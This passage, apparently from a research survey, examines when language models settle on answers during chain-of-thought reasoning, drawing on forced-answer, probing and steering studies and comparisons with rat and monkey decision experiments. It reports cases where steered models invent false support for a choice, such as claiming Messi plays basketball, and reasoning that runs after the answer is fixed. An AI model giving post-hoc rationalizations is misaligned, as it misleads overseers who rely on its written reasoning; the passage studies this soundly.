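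Even so, the written tally is as much the system's own as a shopkeeper's paper tally is the shopkeeper's. Both the model and the shopkeeper make the marks, can check them and rely on them. The sampler does add a risk, since an unlucky draw can put a wrong number in the tally. Someone else can also insert a false count, and the model may use it as if it had produced the count itself. The accumulation would then not be the model's own, but because the count came from someone else, not because it was in the text. Neither kind of tally meets Mele's stricter version of the criterion.

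### Can there be a decision without accumulation?

Gold and Shadlen's definition of a decision requires accumulating evidence, but Mele's doesn't. Everyday cases support Mele's definition on this point. When the shop's chatbot compares 26 days with the 30-day limit, it has all the facts and no noise to average out. A person who made the same comparison at a glance could still decide to pay the refund.

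Even equal weights in a kernel don't prove accumulation. Attention could in principle take in all 40 letters in one step and compare the two totals, which would produce an equally flat kernel. Accumulation also isn't enough for a decision, since a turnstile can keep an accurate count of visitors without deciding anything.

Kernels are more useful as a test of sensitivity to reasons. Most of the evidence in the letter task hardly affects direct answers, so they do badly on this test, while answers after reasoning do well. The absence of a clear bound matters for a different criterion, settling. Researchers can look for the burst of neural activity that ends a monkey's deliberation, but a model's reasoning may end thousands of tokens after its answer last changed.

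## When does a model settle on its answer?

To find when a model settled on its answer, a researcher needs one rule for identifying the model's preferred answer at each stage of its reasoning and another for what counts as a change. Research groups have chosen different rules, and some find that the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, while others find that it becomes stable only near the end.

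### A definition with numbers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give the most exact definition, for questions with two possible answers. At each position $t$ before the answer appears, they calculate how probable the model makes each complete answer, such as "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no", as the next thing it writes. The model's preference at that position is the log-odds

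$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no})$$

which is positive when "yes" is ahead and negative when "no" is ahead. If these were the only two answers, "yes" would have a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\delta_t})$, so a value of 2 corresponds to 0.88.

The settling point is the earliest position where the favored answer is the one the model eventually gives, the log-odds in its favor are at least 2, and the favored answer stays the same at every later position until the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens from the settling point to the answer.

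Suppose the shop's chatbot writes eight tokens about the refund and gives its answer, "yes", as the ninth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds $\delta_t$ | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The preference at position 2 is above the threshold, but it flips to "no" at position 4, so the answer hasn't settled at position 2. "Yes" is ahead from position 5 onwards, but not by enough to meet the threshold until position 6. The settling point is therefore position 6, and the lead is three tokens. The dip to 1.6 at position 7 doesn't change the settling point, because only a change of favored answer counts as a flip.

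If the last value had been −3.8 and the chatbot had answered "no", the settling point would be position 8, even though the first seven values are the same.

With greedy decoding, the simpler test of stopping the model partway and letting it continue can't show early settling, because from any point in its own text the model writes exactly the continuation it wrote before. It reaches the same answer from every starting point, including the first token, even if the answer was undecided until the last line. Forced answers avoid this problem because they leave out the rest of the reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues avoid it by measuring probabilities.

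They applied the definition to a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on two kinds of problem. In the first, the model filled in a five-line form to work out whether the sum of four numbers was even. In the second, it worked out whether the sum of two numbers was greater than the sum of two others. The mean lead was 17 to 20 tokens on the first kind, depending on the wording, and 31 on the second. The answer to the second kind came after about 37 tokens, so the preference had typically settled within the first few tokens, before the model had written out the sums.

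The model also settled early on most of its wrong answers. It got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of these the answer settled before it appeared, by 19 tokens on average.

The leads on the even-or-odd problems are less impressive than their averages suggest. The median was only 9 or 10 tokens, and a repeat with stricter formatting reduced the mean to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens (13.7 on the comparisons). In the original form, the line before the verdict already states whether the total is even or odd, so only a line break and the word "Verdict:" separate "even" from "yes". If the stricter forms had a similar layout, a lead of about four tokens may only mean that the preference settled when the model wrote "even", at which point any reader could already infer the verdict.

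### One jump or several changes

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied much longer texts. They cut off chains of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in its top answer at that point. The models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B, and the questions included competition math, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

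In 3,119 chains of thought by gpt-oss-20b, confidence tended to jump at one sentence. The largest increase from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On math problems, the model's confidence was mostly close to its level either without any reasoning or after all of it. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. Every chain of thought has such a sentence by definition, even if confidence rises steadily, so the evidence for an abrupt change is the size of the increase.

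The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes became confident in an answer that they later dropped. Chains of thought with such intermediate answers were more than twice as long as those without. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same math problem again, it usually went through many of the same intermediate answers, which suggests that they came from the problem rather than from chance in sampling.

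To test whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it, the researchers changed some numbers by up to 5 in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from a 2025 competition. They then forced an answer and checked whether it matched the original.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% of answers preserved | 95% of answers preserved |
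| 50% | 27% of answers preserved | 72% of answers preserved |

The comparison is uneven because when the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, which left the model no intact text from which to recover. When they changed numbers after the boundary, they left the whole derivation up to that point intact. Changing half the numbers in the later text altered 28% of the answers, so that text must have had some influence, although Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. The result supports the weaker conclusion that the answer depends more on the text before the boundary than on the text after it.

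*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent running on gpt-oss-20b that moves around a small grid drawn in text, where it has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the agent writes a chain of thought, with a median length of 1,480 tokens, and then names one of four directions. The researchers forced the agent to choose a direction at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 chains of thought. They defined the settling point as the earliest of these points after which the preferred direction never changes, however small its lead over the others.

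The model's preferred direction settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, after changing six times on average. In 37% of cases, it settled before the model had mentioned any direction as a possible move. In the 753 cases where the model clearly stated its eventual move in a sentence, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

The model's writing changed at around the time its preference settled. Before that point, 68% of its sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on the problem, a bigger shift than ordinary progress through the text would explain. Much of the explicit problem-solving therefore came after the preference had settled. The model may have been checking a move that already looked right from the map, or the extra work may have made no difference.

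Okcu and colleagues describe settling as gradual, which seems to contradict the jumps that Scalena and colleagues found in the same model. Averaging explains part of the contradiction. The mean probability of the eventual move rose smoothly, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, but an average can hide jumps in individual decisions, as it can in recordings from a monkey's neurons. The six changes of direction are better evidence against a single jump, because they occurred within individual decisions. The preference also seems to have kept growing after it settled, since the probability of the eventual move didn't rise above 0.8 and stay there until a median of 65% of the way through the reasoning.

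### Easy and hard questions

Recalling a fact doesn't require a long calculation, so a model might settle sooner on recall questions. Boppana and colleagues tested this by comparing forced answers and probes with a second language model, which read the chain of thought so far and identified the answer it had reached, if any. If forced answers are accurate long before the second model can identify an answer, the first model has an answer that its text doesn't yet show.

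On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge exam that mostly tests recall, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers matched its final answers with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the accuracy of forced answers and of the reader changed during the reasoning. The two slopes differed by an average of 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. The contrast was much weaker for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.334 and 0.185.

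A question's difficulty also depends on which model answers it. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, a probe could generally predict the final answer to a recall question earlier in the reasoning of larger models. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Even on recall questions, some of the reasoning was genuine. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. In those responses, the model reconsidered an earlier step, backtracked or expressed a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. Such steps were therefore more common where the answer was less certain, but Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when they occurred and when the probe's reading changed.

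Datta and colleagues found large differences between types of task. Averaged over four tasks, Qwen3-4B's forced answers changed on only 32% of questions. When they did change, the model wrote an average of about 760 more tokens after the last change.

| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per question | Changes after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice question | 59% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
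| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Math problem with a numeric answer | 19% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

In the last column, Datta and colleagues smoothed out brief flips by counting a new answer only if it persisted for several sentences in a row. Suppose the forced answers after each of six sentences are C, C, C, C, B and C. Without smoothing, the answer seems to settle only at the sixth sentence, where it last changes, but with smoothing it never changes. The figure of 760 tokens seems to depend on this choice, since the equally weighted average across the four tasks is about 760 with smoothing and 550 without.

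In the tool task, which is the closest to the shop's chatbot deciding to issue a refund, the reasoning hardly ever changed the choice, perhaps because the request usually made the right tool obvious. The agents in the grid also chose an action from a short list, but their preferences changed repeatedly.

### When stable answers come late

The results for addition are very different. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of its training. Three of these versions wrote out solutions to addition problems with four-digit and six-digit numbers. Dalton then gave every solution to each of the three versions, cutting it off after each step and asking for the answer. Dalton counted an answer as stable from the first cutoff at which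 it was correct and stayed correct from then on.

Halfway through the reasoning, 0% to 19% of answers were stably correct, depending on the number of digits, which version wrote the solution and which version answered. The range was 0% to 44% at 80% of the way through, and 40% to 84% at the end. Since 19% is less than half of 40%, in every combination most of the answers that became stably correct did so in the second half.

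Before any reasoning, the models could often give the correct sum immediately. Accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the solution, and recovered near the end. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation pushes the model towards the numbers it has just written. If a solution is interrupted after "write down 2, carry 1", the model is more likely to write a partial result next, even if it could have given the full sum a moment earlier.

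A model that can answer immediately may not have settled on that answer. On recall questions, an answer available at the start usually persisted through the reasoning. On addition problems, the answer was often available at the start, unavailable in the middle and available again at the end. The later answer may have come from completing the sum, from checking it, or from information that was present all along, and forced answers don't show which.

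### Why the results differ

| Study | When the answer counts as settled | Where this happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | It leads by log-odds of 2 and is never overtaken | About 15% of the way through comparisons, 60% through even-or-odd problems |
| Scalena and colleagues | Confidence has made its largest jump | 13% to 23% for Gemma, 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b |
| Okcu and colleagues | The preferred move never changes again | Median of 49% |
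| Datta and colleagues | The forced answer never changes again | Before the reasoning for 98% of tool choices and 19% of numeric answers |
| Dalton | The forced answer is correct and stays correct | Mostly in the second half |

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Dalton requires the answer to be correct, so a model that settled on a wrong sum at the first step would never count as settled, though Zhang and colleagues would count it. The largest jump in confidence can also come after the preferred answer has stopped changing, if the model favored that answer only weakly at first.

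A rule that forbids any later change is also sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose a model's preference is fixed from the start, but each forced answer has a 2% chance of coming out differently because of the interruption. With 50 measurements, the chance that all 25 in the second half agree is $0.98^{25}$, or 0.60. The other 40% of answers would seem to settle in the second half, although none of them did. More measurements make this worse, which may partly explain why the agents in the grid settled at a median of 0.32 in the shortest quarter of their chains of thought and 0.60 in the longest, though harder choices probably also took longer.

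The tasks differ in how easily an answer can change. A yes-or-no answer has only one alternative, while a six-digit sum counts as a different answer if even one digit changes. Written addition, unlike a history question, also fills the text with numbers that look like answers.

The choice of questions explains another disagreement. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty matters most to when a model settles, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model matters more. But Scalena's group dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every case in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. That removed the easy questions, on which Boppana's group saw models settle earliest. It also means that the figures for Gemma and gpt-oss-20b may come from partly different questions, because the two models wouldn't have needed reasoning for all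 the same questions.

The results still seem to depend on which model is tested. Three of the groups tested gpt-oss-20b, and their results are fairly close. It settled 43% to 68% of the way through in one study and 49% in another. On Datta and colleagues' math problems, its last change of answer, if it made any, came about 60% of the way through at the high reasoning setting. Gemma's boundary comes much earlier, and no one has shown that its training or its way of writing is the cause.

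### Known only afterwards

If a settling point is just the point after which the preference doesn't change again, every finished answer has one. Okcu and colleagues found one in each of 1,276 decisions. A series of coin tosses also has one, at the start of the final run of heads or tails, which in a long series lasts two tosses on average. A settling point is therefore informative about the process that led to the answer only if it comes unexpectedly early.

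Recognizing the point as it occurs is much harder. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that treated the answer as settled as soon as the log-odds reached 2 in either direction and the last three available readings favored the same answer. On the even-or-odd problems, this happened almost immediately, more than 40 tokens before the answer, and the favored answer matched the eventual one 51% or 52% of the time. The model strongly favored one answer before it had done any arithmetic, but that preference predicted its eventual answer no better than chance. On the comparisons, the answer favored under the same rule matched the eventual one 95% of the time.

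Rules tuned on earlier examples did better. In the stricter version of the experiment, rules that also waited for a set fraction of the reply predicted between 89% and 100% of the answers to new problems. So an observer can learn when a preference is likely to last in a familiar type of text, but this doesn't provide a general sign that an answer has settled.

High confidence doesn't mean that a model has settled on its answer. When the agent in the grid gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preferred move still changed at least once afterwards in 8.9% of cases. Boppana and colleagues describe a similar change when DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and after it had gone through the options, the probe gave that answer a probability of about 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified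 the difference between the two versions and changed its answer.

### Would later evidence still change the answer?

In rats, clicks that came after the estimated moment of commitment no longer influenced the choice. A model's settling point is defined as the point after which its preferred answer stops changing, so the fact that later reasoning leaves the answer unchanged doesn't show the same kind of commitment. The rats also heard clicks that favored the other side, whereas a model writes its own later text, which may contain little that counts against its answer.

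Changing the numbers after the boundary is a partial test, because it adds text that the model didn't write. Most answers stayed the same, but a wrong number in a recheck is weak evidence against an answer when the original calculation is still in the text. The answers also became less stable with more changes.

Okcu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the animal test. They cut the agent's reasoning off at 240 points, added one sentence saying that its second-favorite move was correct, and forced it to choose a move. The following figures cover the 201 cases in which the agent's eventual move was different from the suggested one.

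| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Choice switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption itself doesn't explain the effect. Resistance grew with confidence, but even at the highest confidence level a single sentence usually reversed the preference, whereas a rat that had committed to a choice would have ignored the equivalent click.

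The comparison is still imperfect. The sentence stated a conclusion without giving any new facts about the grid, and it appeared in the middle of what the model would process as its own reasoning. The agent then had to choose immediately. If it had been able to continue, it might have looked at the map again and rejected the suggestion. The researchers also sorted the cases by confidence rather than by whether they came before or after the settling point.

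In a closer counterpart, researchers would add equally strong, real evidence before and after the settling point, let the model finish its reasoning, and measure how much the evidence affected the final answer each time. None of these studies did this. With the shop's chatbot, a researcher could wait until it had settled on "yes" and then add a delivery record showing that the order arrived on 3 February, not 3 March. If the chatbot then answered "no", its preference for "yes" had been stable only because it had not yet received evidence against it.

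## Does a readable answer inside the network show that it has decided?

Researchers often test whether a model has already decided by examining its internal activity with a probe instead of forcing an answer. If the probe predicts the final answer long before the model writes it, they may infer that the model decided early and that the reasoning in between made little difference.

Suppose a researcher records the activity of the shop's chatbot at the end of each customer's message, before any reasoning, and trains a probe that correctly predicts whether the chatbot will say "yes". The chatbot may already have decided, or the probe may only be detecting recent delivery dates, which usually lead to a "yes". If the researcher records the activity later, just before the answer, the probe may detect only that the word "yes" is coming next. Even if the activity contains the answer, the chatbot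 may not use it, because it could work the answer out again from the dates.

### Tool choices before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, argue directly for early decisions. They studied whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool or reply without one on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Their probes used the models' activity just before the first token of reasoning. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen tool call above a randomly chosen reply without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

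The AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe made the same prediction before the reasoning and at the end of it in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early prediction was wrong or the reasoning changed the model's choice.

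The researchers tested whether this activity influences the choice by computing a steering direction from it and using that direction to push the models towards or away from calling a tool. The results below are for the strongest steering, and each figure is based on 100 requests.

| Model and requests | Tool calls dropped | Tool calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
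| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%.) Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so not just any disturbance to the network produces the effect.

The models often justified the choice that steering had produced. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

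Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. Where they agreed, 156 of the 161 added tool calls came with invented support or a weak excuse for ignoring a constraint. When steering made the model drop a tool call, the main change in 61 of 88 cases was that the model hedged, repeatedly reconsidered or wavered between the options. The claim that models rationalize a steered choice therefore fits added calls much better than dropped ones.

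These results show that the direction affects the choice, but not that the model made the choice before it began reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from activity before the reasoning, but applied it to the prompt and to every token the model wrote afterwards. When they switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the same steering changed only 18% to 29% of its choices. If the model had already chosen before reasoning, we would not expect reasoning to make the choice easier to change. More plausibly, steering also altered the reasoning, which then altered the choice.

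### The answer or the question?

If a user asks to play a song and the only available tool controls the volume, the text already largely determines that the model shouldn't call a tool. A probe could detect this mismatch between the request and the tool even if the model had not yet chosen. One way to check is to see how well the choice can be predicted from the text alone.

Mendi and Bent (2026) included this check in *Why2Speak*, a study of when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Qwen3-8B read the conversation so far, reasoned, and chose either to speak or to stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted its choice with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text alone. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. They also fine-tuned the model to choose without reasoning. A probe predicted this version's choice almost perfectly from the start,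 with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone.

The model that reasoned seems to have formed its choice while reasoning. But the high score at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the network was processing its own written reasoning, which may have made the conclusion obvious. Mendi and Bent raise this problem about another of their late probes. The 0.997 score has a similar weakness, since the fine-tuned version wrote its choice immediately after the prompt and the probe may have been detecting the next word.

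They also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning short changed many choices, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so part of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved choices back towards those the model made after reasoning in full, so the content had a modest influence.

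A probe may also work only for the wording it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to estimate Qwen3-4B's log-odds for "yes" over "no". When they trained and tested a probe on the same wording, its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95. When they trained it on other versions of the task and tested it on that wording, the correlation fell to 0.44. A single probe trained on three versions together did well on each, so the information was present in all three, but in a form that varied with the prompt. A direction that predicts the answer in one experiment may therefore not be a general signal that the model has decided.

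### The next word or the final answer?

When language models compare options in their reasoning, they name some that they go on to reject. Just before a model writes a name, its activity must contain whatever it needs to produce that name, even if it later rejects that option. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether a probe might be detecting this preparation rather than a decision.

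Researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles, each with several candidate answers. They selected the solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token just before that wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate about to be named | 0.966 | 0.234 |
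| The final answer | 0.221 | 0.186 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240. The activity at these points contained a lot of information about the next name but little information about the final answer that the probe could use.

Han and colleagues also measured how well a probe could read the final answer as the model approached its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, it was back to 39%. If the peak came from a decision, we would expect the information to remain readable after the model had written the answer. The rapid fall suggests the probe was mostly detecting the next word.

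An insensitive probe could also produce a low score for the final answer. To check this, the researchers added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the activity. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 32%, so the probe could detect at least this kind of signal. The network might store its answer in another form. Llama scored no better than chance on these puzzles when it had to answer without reasoning, so it might also have had no answer yet. The experiment shows only that probes in other studies could have been reading the next word if researchers recorded the activity close to a mention of an answer, not that they were.

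Another experiment by Han and colleagues gave the opposite result. Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and the probes could use activity from all the preceding text. At points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the next option scored 23 percentage points above its baseline in one layer, while the probe for the final answer scored 63 points above its own. Even before any option had appeared in the reasoning, the final-answer probe scored 40 points above its baseline.

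On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, that probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was not simply detecting which answer was correct. This is good evidence that the network contained information about the model's eventual answer. But the model, task, type of probe and points of measurement had all changed, so we can't tell from the comparison why the results were reversed. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task, but failed because the probes for the next mention didn't learn reliably on the puzzles.

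Their causal tests were inconclusive too. They first tested their steering just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote its final answer to a puzzle, where the answer should have been easiest to change. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so its failure elsewhere would not show whether the model had decided. They then replaced all the activity in one layer just before a candidate's name with the activity from just before another candidate's name. The model wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about as rarely as with no replacement. They treat this result as exploratory because they designed the test after the steering had failed.

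### Readable but unused

A network can also contain accurate information that seems to have little effect on its answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe that detects errors in a model's reasoning with an AUC of 0.95. The probe already scores 0.79 at the first step, before any error has appeared in the text. The researchers tried four ways of using this signal to correct the model, and all failed, so they called the signal diagnostic rather than causal. However, one of the four methods replaced activity from faulty reasoning with activity from correct reasoning and made the output incoherent, so its failure can't show whether the signal normally affects the output.

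*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives clearer evidence. When researchers removed an incorrect intermediate value, the share of cases in which a probe signaled an error fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve in proportion. What the probe detected probably didn't directly cause many of the wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to change a preference directly by steering Qwen3-4B along a direction that a probe had found for its log-odds. The strongest steering shifted the log-odds by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction. The preferred answer was ahead by about 2.58 on average, so a shift of 0.115 against it would lower its probability from 0.930 to 0.922. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and in a small test none of the answers the model then wrote changed.

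Doubling the steering strength from 4 to 8 roughly doubled the average shift, so much stronger steering might have changed more answers, though it could also have damaged the text. They also looked at attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information between positions. Some heads predicted the preference with a correlation above 0.9, but steering the most predictive heads moved the log-odds by 0.026, compared with 0.070 for random heads. The places where a preference is easiest to read may therefore not be the best places to change it.

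### Changing the text instead

Edits to the written reasoning have much larger effects. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one of their agent's decisions in the grid and added the start of its reasoning from another decision, in which it had moved in a different direction. They then forced it to choose. Whether they used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the other reasoning, the agent gave the move from that other decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move for the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. When they added an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning, the agent made the intended move in just 1% of cases.

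The transplanted text probably gave the agent a false description of its position, from which the agent worked out a move that would have been sensible there. At the 10% point, the agent had usually not yet named a direction, and most of its early reasoning described the grid. The transplant may therefore have worked without transferring a decision.

Edits to the agent's activity had much less effect. The researchers changed the activity at up to 12 tokens just before the forced choice. Steering produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from a different decision worked more often, but still in only 20.8% of cases even in the best layer.

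Okcu and colleagues chose these tokens because a probe could read there how strongly the agent preferred one move over the others. The probe did not read which move the agent preferred, so it is less surprising that edits there couldn't control that preference. They also had no steering method known to work on this model against which to check their procedure. They conclude only that these particular edits failed, not that the network makes no use of the information.

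Written reasoning can be just as influential in models that control vehicles. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that take in images and write their reasoning before choosing an action. When they replaced the reasoning with incorrect text but kept the images, the model's F1 score for navigation, which penalizes both wrong and missed commands, fell from 72% to 12%. Models they trained to choose the action first and explain it afterwards performed better. Written reasoning can therefore largely determine a choice even when a model could have chosen well without it.

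The two kinds of edit have different effects because every later forward pass can use a change to the text, at every layer, whereas an edit to the activity at a few tokens leaves the rest of the text intact. The network can then recover the original answer from that text, as a model did in Dai and Fan's object-tracking experiment. A failed edit to the activity is therefore only weak evidence that the network has no decision inside it. But the recovery could also mean that the network doesn't keep a decision and works out its preference again from the text at each step. In Bratman's terms, the preference would then be stable because of the reasons for it and not because of an intention.

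### What evidence would be enough?

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. In the click experiment, early activity predicted a rat's turn, but the researchers didn't count it as a commitment because later clicks could still sway the rat.

Observing behavior can also show that researchers have misunderstood what a signal is for. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) takes an example from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realized only after watching the fish hunt that these signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces more localized ones. Testing with localized signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

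Friedman and Duede argue that probes for beliefs and intentions in language models need the same kind of behavioral evidence. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, and a probe that outputs "true" may not distinguish the two. Changing the stakes reveals the difference, because acceptance depends on the stakes and belief should not. For example, a probe might show that the shop's chatbot is treating an order as inside the refund window, but not whether it has concluded this from the dates or is giving the customer the benefit of the doubt.

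To show that a network has made a decision internally, researchers would need four kinds of evidence. The choice should be readable from the network's activity, and more accurately than from the text alone. That activity should reflect the choice itself, not merely the question, the correct answer or the next word. Changing that activity should change the model's subsequent choice. And the choice should persist when the model receives contrary input, unless that input is strong enough to justify changing it.

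Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, come close to testing all four. They gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. Before the reasoning began, their probes predicted the final answer with an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. The probes' directions seemed to represent general concepts such as "impossible" rather than the answer itself.

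Steering along these directions changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. That comparison matters because a model too disrupted to reason would guess, and guessing changes about half the answers to yes-or-no questions. Some steered models produced false claims that supported the new answer, including that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others produced correct facts but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. As in the study of tool calls, though, the steering continued through the reasoning and the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. Steering also had little success on the one reasoning model tested.

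The anachronism questions show why persistence needs a separate test. The probes predicted these answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with a misleading argument for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of them. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed far fewer answers in most cases. The models could usually give the answer without the reasoning, but a misleading argument often changed it. A fair test would use contrary input of different strengths, because giving way to a good argument isn't a failure.

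None of these experiments meets all four requirements, but a single test of the shop's chatbot could. A researcher would look for activity that predicts the chatbot's refund decisions, including its mistaken ones, better than the customers' messages do. They would briefly change that activity before the reasoning starts, leave everything afterwards alone, and see whether the decision changes. They would then add contrary information at different points. A remark that another customer was refused a refund should have less influence after the chatbot has decided than before. A corrected delivery date that puts the order outside the refund window should change the decision at any point before the payment.

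## Do brains and language models reach a choice through the same internal dynamics?

A rat and a language model can both work out which of two signals came up more often and keep to an answer once they have it, but they may do so in very different ways. Luo and colleagues placed a rat's commitment at the point where its brain activity stopped following the clicks it heard and began changing on its own. To find out whether a language model does anything similar, researchers have to compare internal dynamics, meaning how a system's state at one moment leads to its state at the next.

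### Why behavior can't settle the question

A network is recurrent if its connections form a loop, so that activity can return to the units it came from. In a feedforward network, activity only moves onward. Suppose a network has to report whether a string of eight digits contains an odd number of 1s. A recurrent network needs only one unit, which stores "even" or "odd" and flips at every 1. An engineer can turn this into a feedforward network by making eight copies of the unit, one per digit, each of which passes its result to the next. Another feedforward network takes only three layers, comparing the digits in pairs, then combining the pairs into fours and the fours into eight. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes this second design as a shortcut that a transformer can use. All three networks give the same answer for every eight-digit string.

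Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, rely on a general result of this kind. For any recurrent network, some feedforward network can match its outputs as closely as one likes, though it often needs many more neurons. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. Because the implant sends the same signals onward, the person would describe the sound of rain exactly as before.

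The match has practical limits. Eight copies of a unit can't process a ninth digit, so an engineer has to choose in advance how long an input the feedforward version must handle. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, copying a network the size of a human brain this way might take impossibly large resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity.

Recording inside a network can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behavior. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network and a feedforward chain from a few noisy units each. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay can't tell them apart, however many trials they run. Recording one internal unit is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network in about 17 trials.

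### Feedforward in one pass, recurrent over many

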